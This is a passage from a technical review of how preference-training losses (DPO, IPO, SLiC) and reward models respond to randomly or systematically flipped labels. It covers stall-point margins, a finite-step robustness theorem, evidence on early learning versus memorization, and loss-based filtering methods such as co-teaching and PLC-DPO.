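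At the stall point, each correct pair in DPO has a pull of 0.2 and each flipped pair has a pull of 0.8. In IPO the pulls are 0.4 and 1.6. Under either loss, a flipped pair pulls four times as hard as a correct one, but there are four times as many correct pairs, so the total pulls cancel. At a noise rate of 10%, both ratios would be nine.

The stall point is lower when people disagree about the pair even before any labels flip. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that DPO's best margin for a pair is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the recorded label favours the first response. If 80% of people prefer that response and 20% of labels then flip, $q$ is 0.68 and the best margin is 0.75.

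A DPO model has to change a great deal before it reaches its stall point. The margin includes the factor $\beta$, which is commonly set to 0.1. At that value, a margin of 1.39 means that training has multiplied the odds of the better response over the worse one by about a million. IPO's stall point of 0.3 needs a factor of only 20. A short DPO run may end well before the flipped pairs gain this much influence.

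Once the shared direction has stalled, the model can reduce the loss further only through pair-specific features, such as particular names or unusual phrases. Liu and colleagues proved both stages for their two-cloud linear classifier. As the classifier improves, the pulls of correct examples shrink and those of wrong ones grow. Their proof of complete memorization requires the number of features to be between $1-\varepsilon$ and 1 times the number of examples, or 8,000 to 10,000 features for 10,000 examples with 20% wrong labels. When all of a language model's parameters are trained, it has far more adjustable directions than most preference datasets have pairs.

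A single label that favours the worse response does not prove that the label was flipped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider someone who knows a pair's true margin $d$ and must decide from one label whether it was flipped, given a prior flip probability of 50%. Even the best rule is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. At a true margin of 1.39 that is 20%, because people who follow the Bradley-Terry model would choose the worse response that often. Luo et al. also prove that finding every flip in a dataset requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

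### How DPO and IPO treat a flipped pair

DPO's pull never exceeds 1, while IPO's pull grows with the distance from its target margin of 1/2. The table gives each pair's pull as a multiple of its starting value. A negative number means the loss pushes the pair away from its label.

| True-order margin | DPO, correct pair | DPO, flipped pair | IPO, correct pair | IPO, flipped pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
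| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.39 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.77 | 3.77 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.91 | −5 | 7 |

The more confidently an IPO model ranks a flipped pair correctly, the larger that pair's gradient becomes, without limit. The size of this gradient affects the speed of memorization more than the final target does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common view that IPO is more robust to noisy labels because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. This is true of where training ends, since IPO stops pushing the pair's margin once it reaches 1/2 in the wrong direction, while DPO never stops.

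As a result, IPO memorizes flipped labels sooner than DPO in a slightly richer example. Every pair in it has one private feature that no other pair has, all private features are equally strong, and the shared margin is assumed to adjust much faster than the private ones. With 20% of pairs flipped, IPO holds the shared margin at 0.3 while the private features move the flipped pairs' margins from 0.3 through zero to −0.5. Under DPO, the flipped pairs start from 1.39 and take about ten times as long to reach zero at the same step size. IPO's pull at the start of training is twice DPO's, but after correcting for that, DPO still takes about five times as long.

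Clean accuracy never falls in the example. A new pair has no trained private feature, so its margin is just the shared one, which stays positive under both losses. The model memorizes every flipped label and still ranks all new pairs correctly, so the order claim holds but the peak claim fails. Clean accuracy can drop only if the features the model uses to memorize also affect the margins of other pairs.

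Qu and colleagues also found no obvious advantage for IPO. They trained Llama-2-7B with IPO and with DPO on preference pairs, some of them randomly flipped, and had GPT-5.1 compare the resulting models' responses to 800 prompts. With 20% of the summarization pairs flipped, IPO won 10% of the comparisons and lost about half, with the rest tied. With 40% flipped, it won 11% and lost 24%. They didn't test noise rates below 20%, so IPO may have been the weaker method in their set-up even without noise.

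### Im and Li's finite-step theorem

Im and Li prove a theorem that extends the first-step argument to new pairs. Their setting has only two responses, $y_+$ and $y_-$, each a single token, and training changes only the model's last layer. The model represents each prompt as a unit vector in $d$ dimensions. Prompts for which $y_+$ is better form one cloud of vectors, and the others form a second. Each cloud follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cloud gathers around its mean, and $2\phi$ is the angle between the two means.

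The dataset has $N \ge 25$ pairs with labels flipped at random, and $d \ge 64$. The theorem limits the training time $t$ and the noise rate:

$$0 < t \le \frac{\sin(\delta)\,\tau}{4\beta^2 D}, \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate, $\delta$ controls how far the decision boundary may turn after the first step, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, $\phi$ and $\delta$. $D$ bounds the curvature of the loss. It is 1/4 for DPO and 2 for IPO, so the permitted time is eight times shorter for IPO. If the clouds are also far enough apart, then with probability at least $1 - \frac4N - \frac{8}{N^2d^2}$ the share of new pairs that the model misranks is at most

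$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$.

If the two kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart and the dataset is large, a briefly trained model makes very few errors on new pairs, even when the noise rate is close to one half. The required number of pairs grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so tolerating 40% noise takes about nine times as many pairs as tolerating 20%.

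The proof builds on the first training step, whose direction is the difference between the average vectors of the two labelled groups. Random flips shrink that difference by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ on average, and with enough pairs its direction stays close to what it would be without flips. The time limit then keeps the decision boundary from turning far from its position after the first step.

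That limit is very tight. The formal version of the theorem requires

$$\frac{\gamma}{5(\gamma+2)} - \cos\phi - 2\sqrt{\delta} > 0.$$

The first term is always below 1/5, so $\delta$ must be below 0.01. Im and Li's margin equations then imply that no DPO margin can grow beyond about 0.01 within the permitted time. At 20% noise, that is less than 1% of the way to the stall point.

The same inequality requires $\cos\phi$ to be below 1/5, so the two clouds must be at least 157° apart. The theorem also requires $\tan\phi \le \sqrt{\log N}$, so it applies only with more than 26 billion pairs. Im and Li report separations for two real sets of statements in Llama-3.1-8B that correspond to angles of roughly 2° and 8°. The theorem therefore supports the mechanism better than it supports any particular noise rate, although accuracy also held up under moderate noise in their language-model experiments.

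The guarantee covers only new pairs, not the flipped training pairs. Each flipped pair has pulled the boundary toward its own wrong label, so the model may rank these pairs less accurately than new ones, even though both come from the same clouds. The permitted training time ends long before memorization could become visible, so the theorem neither supports nor contradicts the peak claim.

### When the premises fail

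The first-step argument assumes that pairs share features, that label flips are independent of content, that most labels are correct, and that correct and flipped pairs have gradients of similar size. Each assumption can fail in ordinary preference data.

A mislabelled pair may share few features with the correctly labelled pairs that could counteract it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one response names Canberra as Australia's capital and the other names Sydney. If the label is flipped, training on this pair raises the probability of "Sydney". Thousands of other pairs may favour accurate answers, but few are likely to mention Canberra. They still help if the model has a general feature for accuracy that this pair also uses. Without such a feature, counteracting the flipped label at 20% noise takes about four other pairs whose gradients each have a cosine of 0.5 with the flipped pair's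 gradient. If a pair shares no features with any other, training fits its label from the first step, whether or not the label is correct.

Under instance-dependent noise, the expected first step becomes the average of $(1-2\varepsilon_x)\nabla m$, where $\varepsilon_x$ is each pair's own flip probability. Im and Li suggest that their theorem would still apply with $\varepsilon$ set to the average flip probability. That is reasonable if the flip probabilities vary independently of the features the model learns from, but not otherwise.

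Suppose that the better response is the longer one in half of the pairs, and that hurried annotators mislabel 40% of those pairs and none of the others. Along a general quality feature, the two halves contribute $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6$ of the clean step, the same as with random flips at the average noise rate of 20%. Along a length feature, the contributions would cancel with clean labels, because longer responses are better only half the time. With the noisy labels, they sum to $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.4$, so the model starts to favour shorter responses in its first step. If the length feature affects margins more than 1.5 times as strongly as the quality feature, the model also misranks the pairs in which the longer response is better from the beginning, including the correctly labelled ones.

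*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) created this kind of noise deliberately by flipping pairs in Anthropic's HH data according to response length, which introduced a bias toward shorter responses. It tested a training method on these flips and on random ones. Real annotators more often favour longer answers, but the calculation is the same with the sign reversed.

Correct labels must be in the majority among the pairs that share a feature, not only in the dataset as a whole. Where $\varepsilon_x$ is above one half, $1-2\varepsilon_x$ is negative, and those pairs push the model the wrong way on average from the first step. Im and Li prove that, in their setting, the expected errors at noise rates $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ add up to exactly one. This symmetry is the ambiguity that Xu and colleagues face with FA-DPO. Luo and colleagues resolve it by starting from an ordinary DPO model,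 which amounts to assuming that most labels are right.

A minority of wrong labels can cancel the correct majority if their gradients are large enough. At 20% noise, the flipped pairs' gradients along the shared direction must be four times as large, and at 40% noise, 1.5 times is enough. This can happen even when all pairs start with equal pulls, because a pair's gradient is its pull multiplied by $\nabla m$, and in DPO $\nabla m$ sums contributions from every token. Long responses can therefore produce larger gradients, and Xu and colleagues expect more labelling errors on long responses.

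Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a bound on the gradient bias. They calculate that the best weight for a token falls exponentially with the product of the pair's flip probability and the size of the token's gradient. Both quantities are hard to obtain in practice, so their method instead uses the token's probability under the model, ranked against the rest of the batch.

### When wrong labels come first

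The main counterexample to the usual order is Liu and Lu's modular-addition networks, which at first fit the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. This early lead was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

They explain this by splitting the gradient into a part from the correct examples and a part from the wrong ones. Early in training the two parts conflicted, but each step still reduced the loss on both groups. There were fewer wrong examples, so each one accounted for a larger share of its group's reduction in loss.

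The same split works for preference pairs. Let $G_c$ be the sum of $\nabla m_i$ over the correct pairs and $G_f$ the sum over the flipped pairs, both in the true order. The first step is proportional to $G_c - G_f$. Per pair, the two groups move toward their labels at rates proportional to

$$\frac{G_c \cdot (G_c - G_f)}{1-\varepsilon} \ \text{ (correct)}, \qquad \frac{-G_f \cdot (G_c - G_f)}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ (flipped)}.$$

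If the pairs have a strong common direction, $G_c$ and $G_f$ point the same way and $G_c$ is longer. The flipped rate is then negative, meaning that flipped pairs move away from their wrong labels. But if the true-order gradients cancel across the dataset, so that $R = 0$, then $G_f = -G_c$. In that case, flipped pairs move toward their labels $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as fast as correct ones, which is 4 times as fast at 20% noise and 19 times at 5%. This pattern fits the larger lead that Liu and Lu saw at low noise rates.

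Near-cancellation is plausible in modular addition. Whatever the first number is, every answer from 0 to 112 is equally common, so neither number alone helps predict the answer, and an untrained network has no simple shared feature to learn. Accordingly, test accuracy improved only long after the networks had memorized the training set.

Liu and Lu's MNIST run also shows the reversed order, but only to the extent chance would produce, so it is not evidence of early memorization. After one step with 20% of labels wrong, their network matched 10.75% of the wrong labels and 2.89% of the correct ones. A network that errs on 97.11% of images, with its errors unrelated to the labels, would match 10.79% of the wrong labels, because each error has a one-in-nine chance of matching. After the second step, the network matched 5.71% of the wrong labels, compared with 5.77% expected by chance. In modular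 addition there are 112 possible wrong answers, so chance would match less than 1% of the wrong labels.

For preference pairs, the reversal needs an overlap $R$ below 1, meaning that the directions that improve different pairs mostly oppose one another. This is probably rare in a pretrained language model, which already has features such as relevance and fluency that distinguish good responses from bad ones across many prompts. Cancellation is more likely along particular features in mixed data. If the preferred responses comply with ordinary requests in half of a dataset and refuse dangerous ones in the other half, the two halves push the model's tendency to comply in opposite directions, and the model must distinguish the two kinds of request before it can fit both.

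Batch size should also matter. Liu and Lu expect small batches to weaken or remove the effect, because a step that helps the model memorize the wrong labels in one batch seldom helps with those in the next. Preference training normally uses small batches. Computing $R$ on a sample of trusted pairs before training would be a more direct check. A value well above 2.67 would predict early recovery at 20% random noise, if the flipped pairs resemble the rest.

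## Evidence from reward models

Reward models are the simplest place to look for early learning in preference data. A loss above $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) on a pair means the model ranks that pair against its label. Several groups have trained reward models on data with known flipped labels, and one has followed individual pairs through training. Their results fit the claim that models learn correctly labeled pairs before flipped ones, but none of them measured that order directly.

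### Following individual pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs and computed each training pair's mean loss across epochs, the variance of that loss, and the share of epochs in which the model ranked the pair as labelled. Most pairs had a low mean loss. The researchers called the half with the lowest mean loss "robust", the half with the highest mean loss "non-robust", and the half with the highest variance "ambiguous". Every ambiguous pair is therefore also either robust or non-robust. The model's predictions for the ambiguous pairs were close to random, and when the researchers read through them, they found a number that people would struggle to judge.

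They then trained a new reward model on each half and used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared each language model's responses with those of a supervised fine-tuned baseline. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training data for the reward model | Helpfulness prompts: wins / losses | Harmlessness prompts: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
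| Full dataset | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

Training on the robust half of the data gave better results than training on all of it, so adding the high-loss pairs in the non-robust half made the results worse. Those pairs aren't necessarily mislabelled, though. On harmlessness prompts, the model trained with the non-robust half still won more often than it lost. If 15% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, as Song and colleagues estimated, at most 30% of the non-robust half can be mislabelled, even if it contains every error in the dataset.

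Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) came closer to identifying wrong labels in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' margins for each pair. The average margin was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average preferred the response labelled worse, even after training on those labels. New reward models trained only on the lowest-margin pairs did worse than chance on validation data, but did better when those pairs' labels were reversed. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest margins, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. The ten models had apparently learned to rank many mislabelled pairs correctly, though GPT-4 may share some of their biases.

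Neither experiment shows when the models fitted each group. Wang and colleagues measured finished models, and Zhang and colleagues' statistics don't depend on the order of the epochs. Suppose a flipped pair has losses of 1.6, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 over five epochs. The model ranks it in the true order at first and later memorizes the wrong label, which is the early-learning pattern. If the sequence is reversed, the model fits the wrong label first and recovers later. Both sequences have a mean loss of 0.8, the same variance and an accuracy of 40%.

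Different kinds of pair can also have similar averages. If a model memorizes a flipped pair halfway through training, that pair will have high variance and an accuracy near 50%. Near-ties can have the same profile, so the ambiguous group may contain both.

### Where flipped pairs end up

Zhang and colleagues also introduced known errors by flipping 40% of the training labels at random. They then trained a standard reward model and sorted the training pairs by their loss under the final model. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 78% were flipped, compared with the 40% expected in a random selection.

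This supports the order claim. By the end of training (two epochs in the HH-RLHF runs), the model had fitted correct labels much better than flipped ones. If it had fitted both equally well from the start, the losses on the two would have been similar.

Random selection is a low bar, however. Any model with some ability to rank pairs will give flipped pairs higher losses, even if it never fits individual labels. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and ranks a share $a$ of all pairs in the true order. It then contradicts the labels on

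$$0.4a + 0.6(1-a) = 0.6 - 0.2a$$

of the training pairs. This is never below 40%, so every pair in the highest-loss 40% is one whose label the model contradicts. A flipped pair can be in that group only if the model ranks it in the true order, which happens for a share $a$ of them. The model therefore can't place more than a share $a$ of the flipped pairs in the high-loss group, and flipped pairs can't make up more than a share $a$ of that group.

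With 40% of pairs flipped, the standard reward models ranked 60% of held-out HH-RLHF pairs and 63% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly. If the 78% comes from either dataset, it is above the limit, which suggests that training had lowered the losses of individual correct pairs more than those of individual flipped pairs. Zhang and colleagues also examined losses on Skywork-Reward, a more carefully selected dataset, but they don't report held-out accuracy for it. If the 78% comes from Skywork-Reward, a model with an accuracy of 78% or more could explain it even if training had no such effect.

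The recovered fraction may differ from 78%, which is the share of flipped pairs that fall in the highest-loss 40%. The model recovers a flipped pair when the loss exceeds 0.69, so the recovered fraction is at most 78% if the cutoff for the highest-loss 40% is below 0.69, and at least 78% if it is above. A single measurement at the end of training also can't show whether the model memorized the other 22% of flipped pairs late in training or ranked them wrongly from the first step.

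### Filtering pairs by their loss

If flipped pairs tend to have high losses, a developer could discard high-loss pairs during training. This risks confirmation bias, in which a model's existing errors determine what it learns next. For example, a reward model that has begun to score longer answers too highly gives low losses to pairs whose labels prefer the longer answer. Filtering by that model's losses keeps those pairs and discards the ones that could correct the error.

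Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this in image classification with *Co-teaching*, which trains two networks that choose low-loss examples for each other. The method relies on early learning, so it discards few examples at first and more over the first ten epochs.

Zhang and colleagues adapted this idea in a method they call Collaborative Reward Modeling. At the start of each epoch, it sorts the training pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, so that easy pairs come first. For every batch, each of two reward models selects the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. The method discards 20% of the batch in the runs with 0% or 20% added flips, and 30% in the runs with 40%. After training, the developer keeps whichever model does better on held-out data.

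The parts were removed one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, after training on HH-RLHF.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model, sorting but no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model that filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
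| Two models that exchange pairs, no sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Full method | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Self-selection, in which a model filters its own data, did better than standard training but worse than having the model sort the data and keep all of it. The gap between self-selection and sorting was largest with 40% of pairs flipped, at 3.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but counting the flipped and correct pairs that self-selection discarded would test the explanation more directly.

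The full method's gain is weaker evidence about flipped labels than its size suggests. With 40% of labels flipped, the method beat the standard model by 9.9 points, but sorting without filtering accounts for 7.1 of them. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF itself, the full method's advantage was only 1.1 points.

Sorting may even work against the filter. If batches follow the sorted order, flipped pairs will be concentrated in the last batches, but the method discards the same share of every batch. If sorting separated flipped pairs from correct ones perfectly, the filter would discard 30% of each, and the remaining data would still be 40% flipped.

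Zhang and colleagues sort the pairs because they think noisy labels already shape a reward model's early judgments. If so, two models that exchange pairs could pass their early mistakes to each other. Their view conflicts with co-teaching's assumption that early judgments are mostly sound. The first-step calculation in the previous section favours that assumption for random flips, but not for errors that share a pattern.

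The ablations are inconclusive. Removing the sorting step lowered performance by 2.6 points with no added label flips and by 2.1 points with either 20% or 40% added flips. If sorting mainly protected early judgments from wrong labels, its benefit should have grown with the number of flips. The researchers also did not measure early judgments separately.

Filtering by loss also depends on how errors are distributed. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods generally assume every example has the same noise rate. If most labels on a recognizable kind of example are wrong, a loss filter would discard the correct ones. *CleanRM* also concludes from the expected loss that a high noise rate forces the model to memorize wrong feedback, but the expected loss describes the goal of training, not when the model memorizes wrong feedback.

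### How many flips can a reward model tolerate?

Reward models often remain fairly accurate when many of their training labels are wrong. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained four reward models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Llama2-7B kept 79% on HH-RLHF and 95% on LMSYS, a dataset of chatbot comparisons.

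These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because a model that guesses at random gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing would still retain 71% of that. A model that retains 90% has an accuracy of 63%, which is 13 points above chance instead of 20.

The effect of flipped labels also depends on the test set. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, flipping 40% of the HH-RLHF training labels lowered a standard model's accuracy by only 2 percentage points on RewardBench, but from 68% to 60% on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. The accuracy of a model trained on Skywork-Reward fell from 84% to 61% on RewardBench.

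A small loss in a reward model's accuracy can come with a larger effect on the language model trained against it. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with 30% of labels flipped, a language model trained against the noisy reward model won 49% of its comparisons, while one trained against a clean reward model won 74%. A separate reward model, used as a proxy for human judgment, scored the noisy run's responses lower late in reinforcement learning.

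In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, the models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely as added label flips pushed their predictions toward 50-50. On UltraFeedback, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30% flips.

The fall in confidence is expected from the shared margin described in the previous section, which stalls at a 70% probability for the better response when 30% of labels are flipped. The study likewise concludes that noise made predictions more uncertain instead of reversing them. These predictions were for test pairs, though, so they don't show whether the models had memorized flipped training pairs.

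This tolerance has a limit. *PaTaRM* (2025) retrained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on randomly flipped labels. Their peak performance declined steadily with noise and reached chance when half the labels were flipped, the point at which the expected first gradient step is zero.

### Why tolerance is not early learning

A reward model's accuracy at the end of training shows how well it tolerates flipped labels, but early learning concerns how that accuracy changed during training. Suppose a model trained with 20% of its labels flipped ends with a clean accuracy of 65%. It may never have memorized the flipped pairs, perhaps because training was too short. It may have memorized all of them using details that don't affect other pairs, so its clean accuracy never fell. Or it may have reached 72% and then fallen to 65% as it memorized them. All three models would look equally tolerant, but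 early stopping would help only the last one.

An experiment with several epochs of training comes closer to distinguishing these cases. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs to predict the ratings in HelpSteer2, where annotators rate the difference between two responses on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They had replaced some of the ratings with random levels.

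Their noise rates give the share of labels replaced with a random level, not the share reversed. A random level reverses a clear preference three times out of seven, turns it into a tie once, and keeps its direction the other three times. The table converts these rates to the share of labels reversed.

| Labels replaced at random | Clear preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
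| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one level, and accuracy stayed between 81% and 85% even when they moved every label. We can infer little about flipped pairs from this, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

They plotted accuracy on the noisy training labels and on clean validation labels over the five epochs. Training accuracy was lower when more labels were wrong. For the one-level moves, validation accuracy hardly changed, and they took the lower training accuracy as evidence that the model was not memorizing the wrong labels. Memorization would have produced high training accuracy.

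But the training curves combine the original labels with the corrupted ones. For example, if researchers replaced half the labels at random, a training accuracy of 55% could mean that the model matched 55% of both kinds of label, and so had fitted many of the random ones. It could also mean that the model matched 95% of the original labels and 15% of the replacements, about what guessing would give. The model was certainly able to fit individual labels. Without added noise, it predicted the exact level for 60% of training pairs after five epochs, but for only 30% of test pairs.

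A larger experiment kept its noisy labels fixed, which memorization requires, but used each pair only once. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built 300,000 preference pairs from 1,000 prompts and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. They drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of these differed from the noiseless labels. They then trained smaller reward models and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt.

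The true reward of the chosen responses grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training pairs, with or without noise. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it. These figures measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

Training made a single pass through the data, so no model saw a flipped pair twice. Keeping each pair's label fixed was therefore equivalent to drawing a new label each time the pair appeared. The noise was also concentrated on pairs with similar rewards, where a mistake matters least. The experiment shows that reward models can learn from a large amount of data with this kind of noise, but memorization was unlikely to appear in this setup.

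### The missing measurement

None of these reward-model studies plots the recovered fraction over time, but researchers have measured it over time in other settings. Baygorrea and Gomes measured it for handwritten digits, where memorization reached its halfway point around epochs 18 to 23, long after test accuracy had peaked. For arithmetic, Du and colleagues tracked accuracy on correctly labelled training problems, on new problems, and on mislabelled training problems, which they scored separately against the wrong labels and the true answers.

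The same experiment would be straightforward for a reward model. Researchers would start with pairs whose labels they trust, flip a random 20%, and record the flips. They would pause training at regular intervals to score the flipped training pairs, the correct training pairs, and a set of held-out pairs. With 2,000 flipped pairs, an estimated recovered fraction near 70% would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is small enough to reveal a modest gap from clean accuracy.

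Separate scoring matters because the losses that training software normally records can be misleading. In the first epoch, the software calculates each pair's loss before the model has trained on that pair, so a high loss on a flipped pair shows only that the model can rank pairs it hasn't seen. Memorization can't appear in these records until the second epoch, and a two-epoch run would record only one loss for each pair after the model has trained on it.

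Measurements should start within the first few updates, because the reversed order that Liu and Lu found appeared at the start of training. They should continue for several epochs, even though performance may collapse sooner, as *Command A* (2025) reports for a second epoch on the same data. The comparison run without flips should use the same pairs in the same order.

Researchers could separate early learning from information already in the language model by freezing the model and training only a linear scoring layer on a separate set of trusted pairs. That layer's rankings of the responses in the flipped pairs would serve as a baseline.

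Zhang and colleagues recorded losses for individual pairs across epochs on the original HH-RLHF data, and in other runs they knew which labels they had flipped. Tracking the flipped pairs through those runs would show whether the model first predicted the original labels and later memorized the flipped ones.

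## Evidence from DPO and IPO

DPO computes the margin of every training pair as part of its loss, so the measurement missing from the reward-model studies would take little extra work here. Published experiments make only part of that measurement. Some vary the noise rate but measure only the final model. Others track margins, but they correct labels during training or use data without known flipped labels.

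### Final accuracy as noise rises

Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of short statements from Anthropic's persona data, which covers attitudes that a model might express. One set concerns a "desire to remove safety precautions", and the other a "willingness to make acausal trades", which are deals between agents that can't communicate. One answer is preferred for some statements, and the opposite answer for the rest. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points, trained for two epochs on 90% of each set, and tested on the remaining 10%. They averaged the results over ten runs per setting.

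They did this with DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, which in their version is $\max(0, 1-z)$. SLiC's gradient with respect to a pair's margin has constant size until the margin reaches 1, then drops to zero. If all pairs share a margin $m$ and fewer than half are flipped, the average SLiC loss is lowest at $m = 1$ whatever the noise rate, whereas the best shared margin for DPO and IPO shrinks as noise rises. The gradient from a flipped pair also never grows under SLiC. The three losses therefore treat flipped pairs quite differently once margins are large, but at zero margins a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected step by $1-2\varepsilon$ under all three.

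Accuracy on the acausal-trade statements held steady until a higher noise rate, while accuracy on the safety-precaution statements began to fall roughly linearly at a much lower one. Im and Li attribute this difference to how well the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of statement in each set. They measured separation as the distance between the average final-layer vectors of the two kinds. They also repeated the experiment with two other models.

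| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The instruction-tuned model was the most robust to noise on both sets, and the small model was the least robust. The comparison between the two 8B models is more informative because they have the same size and architecture. Earlier training had given the instruction-tuned model better-separated representations, so some of its robustness came from distinctions it could make before training on any noisy pairs. Greater separation helped little beyond a certain point.

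Im and Li describe the same pattern for all three losses and do not rank them. The first-step calculation predicts this if training stayed in its early phase, but results from finished models can't confirm that it did. In the poorly separated set, noise might have lowered accuracy because the models had not yet learned the weakened common signal, or because they had begun to memorize flipped pairs during the second epoch. Accuracy on the flipped training pairs would distinguish these explanations, but the experiment measured accuracy only on test pairs.

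They also trained a linear classifier on artificial data with 512 features, for ten epochs and 100 trials per setting. Tighter clusters and more examples kept accuracy high at higher noise rates. The smallest datasets had fewer examples than features, so the classifier could eventually have fit every wrong label. Ten epochs of gradient descent may have been too few for that, so this experiment has the same ambiguity.

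### Flipped labels slow training down

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) is one of the few papers to track DPO during training with known flips. It swapped the responses in 10% or 30% of pairs and used KL divergence to measure how much the trained model's probability distribution differed from the reference model's. Over one epoch, the KL divergence grew more slowly when more pairs were flipped. In a separate comparison, a model trained with 40% of pairs flipped performed much worse than one trained on the original data.

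The slowdown fits the calculation for early steps. With 10% of pairs flipped, the expected step is 80% as long as with clean labels, and with 30% flipped it is 40% as long. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the model moves, so after the same few steps it should reach about 64% and 16% of its clean-label value, respectively. These figures are rough because random variation between batches also moves the model. Later in training, the model would slow further because the shared margin stalls at a lower value.

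If the model had fitted flipped pairs as readily as correct ones, it would have had to learn many exceptions, which would probably have moved it further from the reference model. The slower movement is therefore modest evidence against rapid memorization. It also suggests that poor results after one epoch may come from undertraining. If the model has moved only part of the way in the right direction, stopping it earlier would make it worse.

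### Using margins to find flipped pairs

*PLC-DPO* provides more direct evidence about individual flipped pairs. The method tries to identify wrong labels during training and correct them. For each pair, it estimates how strongly the evidence favours trusting the label, reversing it, or treating the pair as a tie.

The evidence is the pair's DPO margin, standardized against recent batches. If $\mu$ and $s$ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins, the standardized margin is $u = (z-\mu)/s$. The three weights are then proportional to

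$$a_{\text{clean}}\,e^{u/\tau_1}, \qquad a_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-u/\tau_1}, \qquad a_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|u|/\tau_2},$$

where the $a$ values are starting weights and the $\tau$ values control how sharply the weights respond to $u$. A high margin favours the recorded label, a low one favours reversing it, and a margin near the average gives the tie option its best chance. The method mixes three losses in these proportions: ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that draws the margin toward zero.

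This evidence is no use at the start of training because every margin is zero. After a few steps the margins differ, but mostly by small amounts that depend on which batches came first. Dividing the margins by their small standard deviation would magnify these differences and produce confident corrections based on batch order. Reversing a correct label would then push the model further in the wrong direction. The method therefore runs ordinary DPO for a warm-up period, by default the first 7% of training, and then phases in the correction. A confidence gate also keeps the loss close to DPO for any pair whose three weights are nearly equal.

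With 20% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.473 for the flipped pairs and 0.197 for the unmodified ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.731. This is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unmodified pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

To relate this to the recovered fraction, suppose that true-order margins follow the same bell curve for flipped and unmodified pairs, so the model has memorized nothing. An AUROC of 0.731 then corresponds to ranking about 67% of pairs in their true order. This conversion is rough, partly because the unmodified pairs contain natural errors. By this estimate, the signal is about as strong as we would expect from a moderately accurate preference model.

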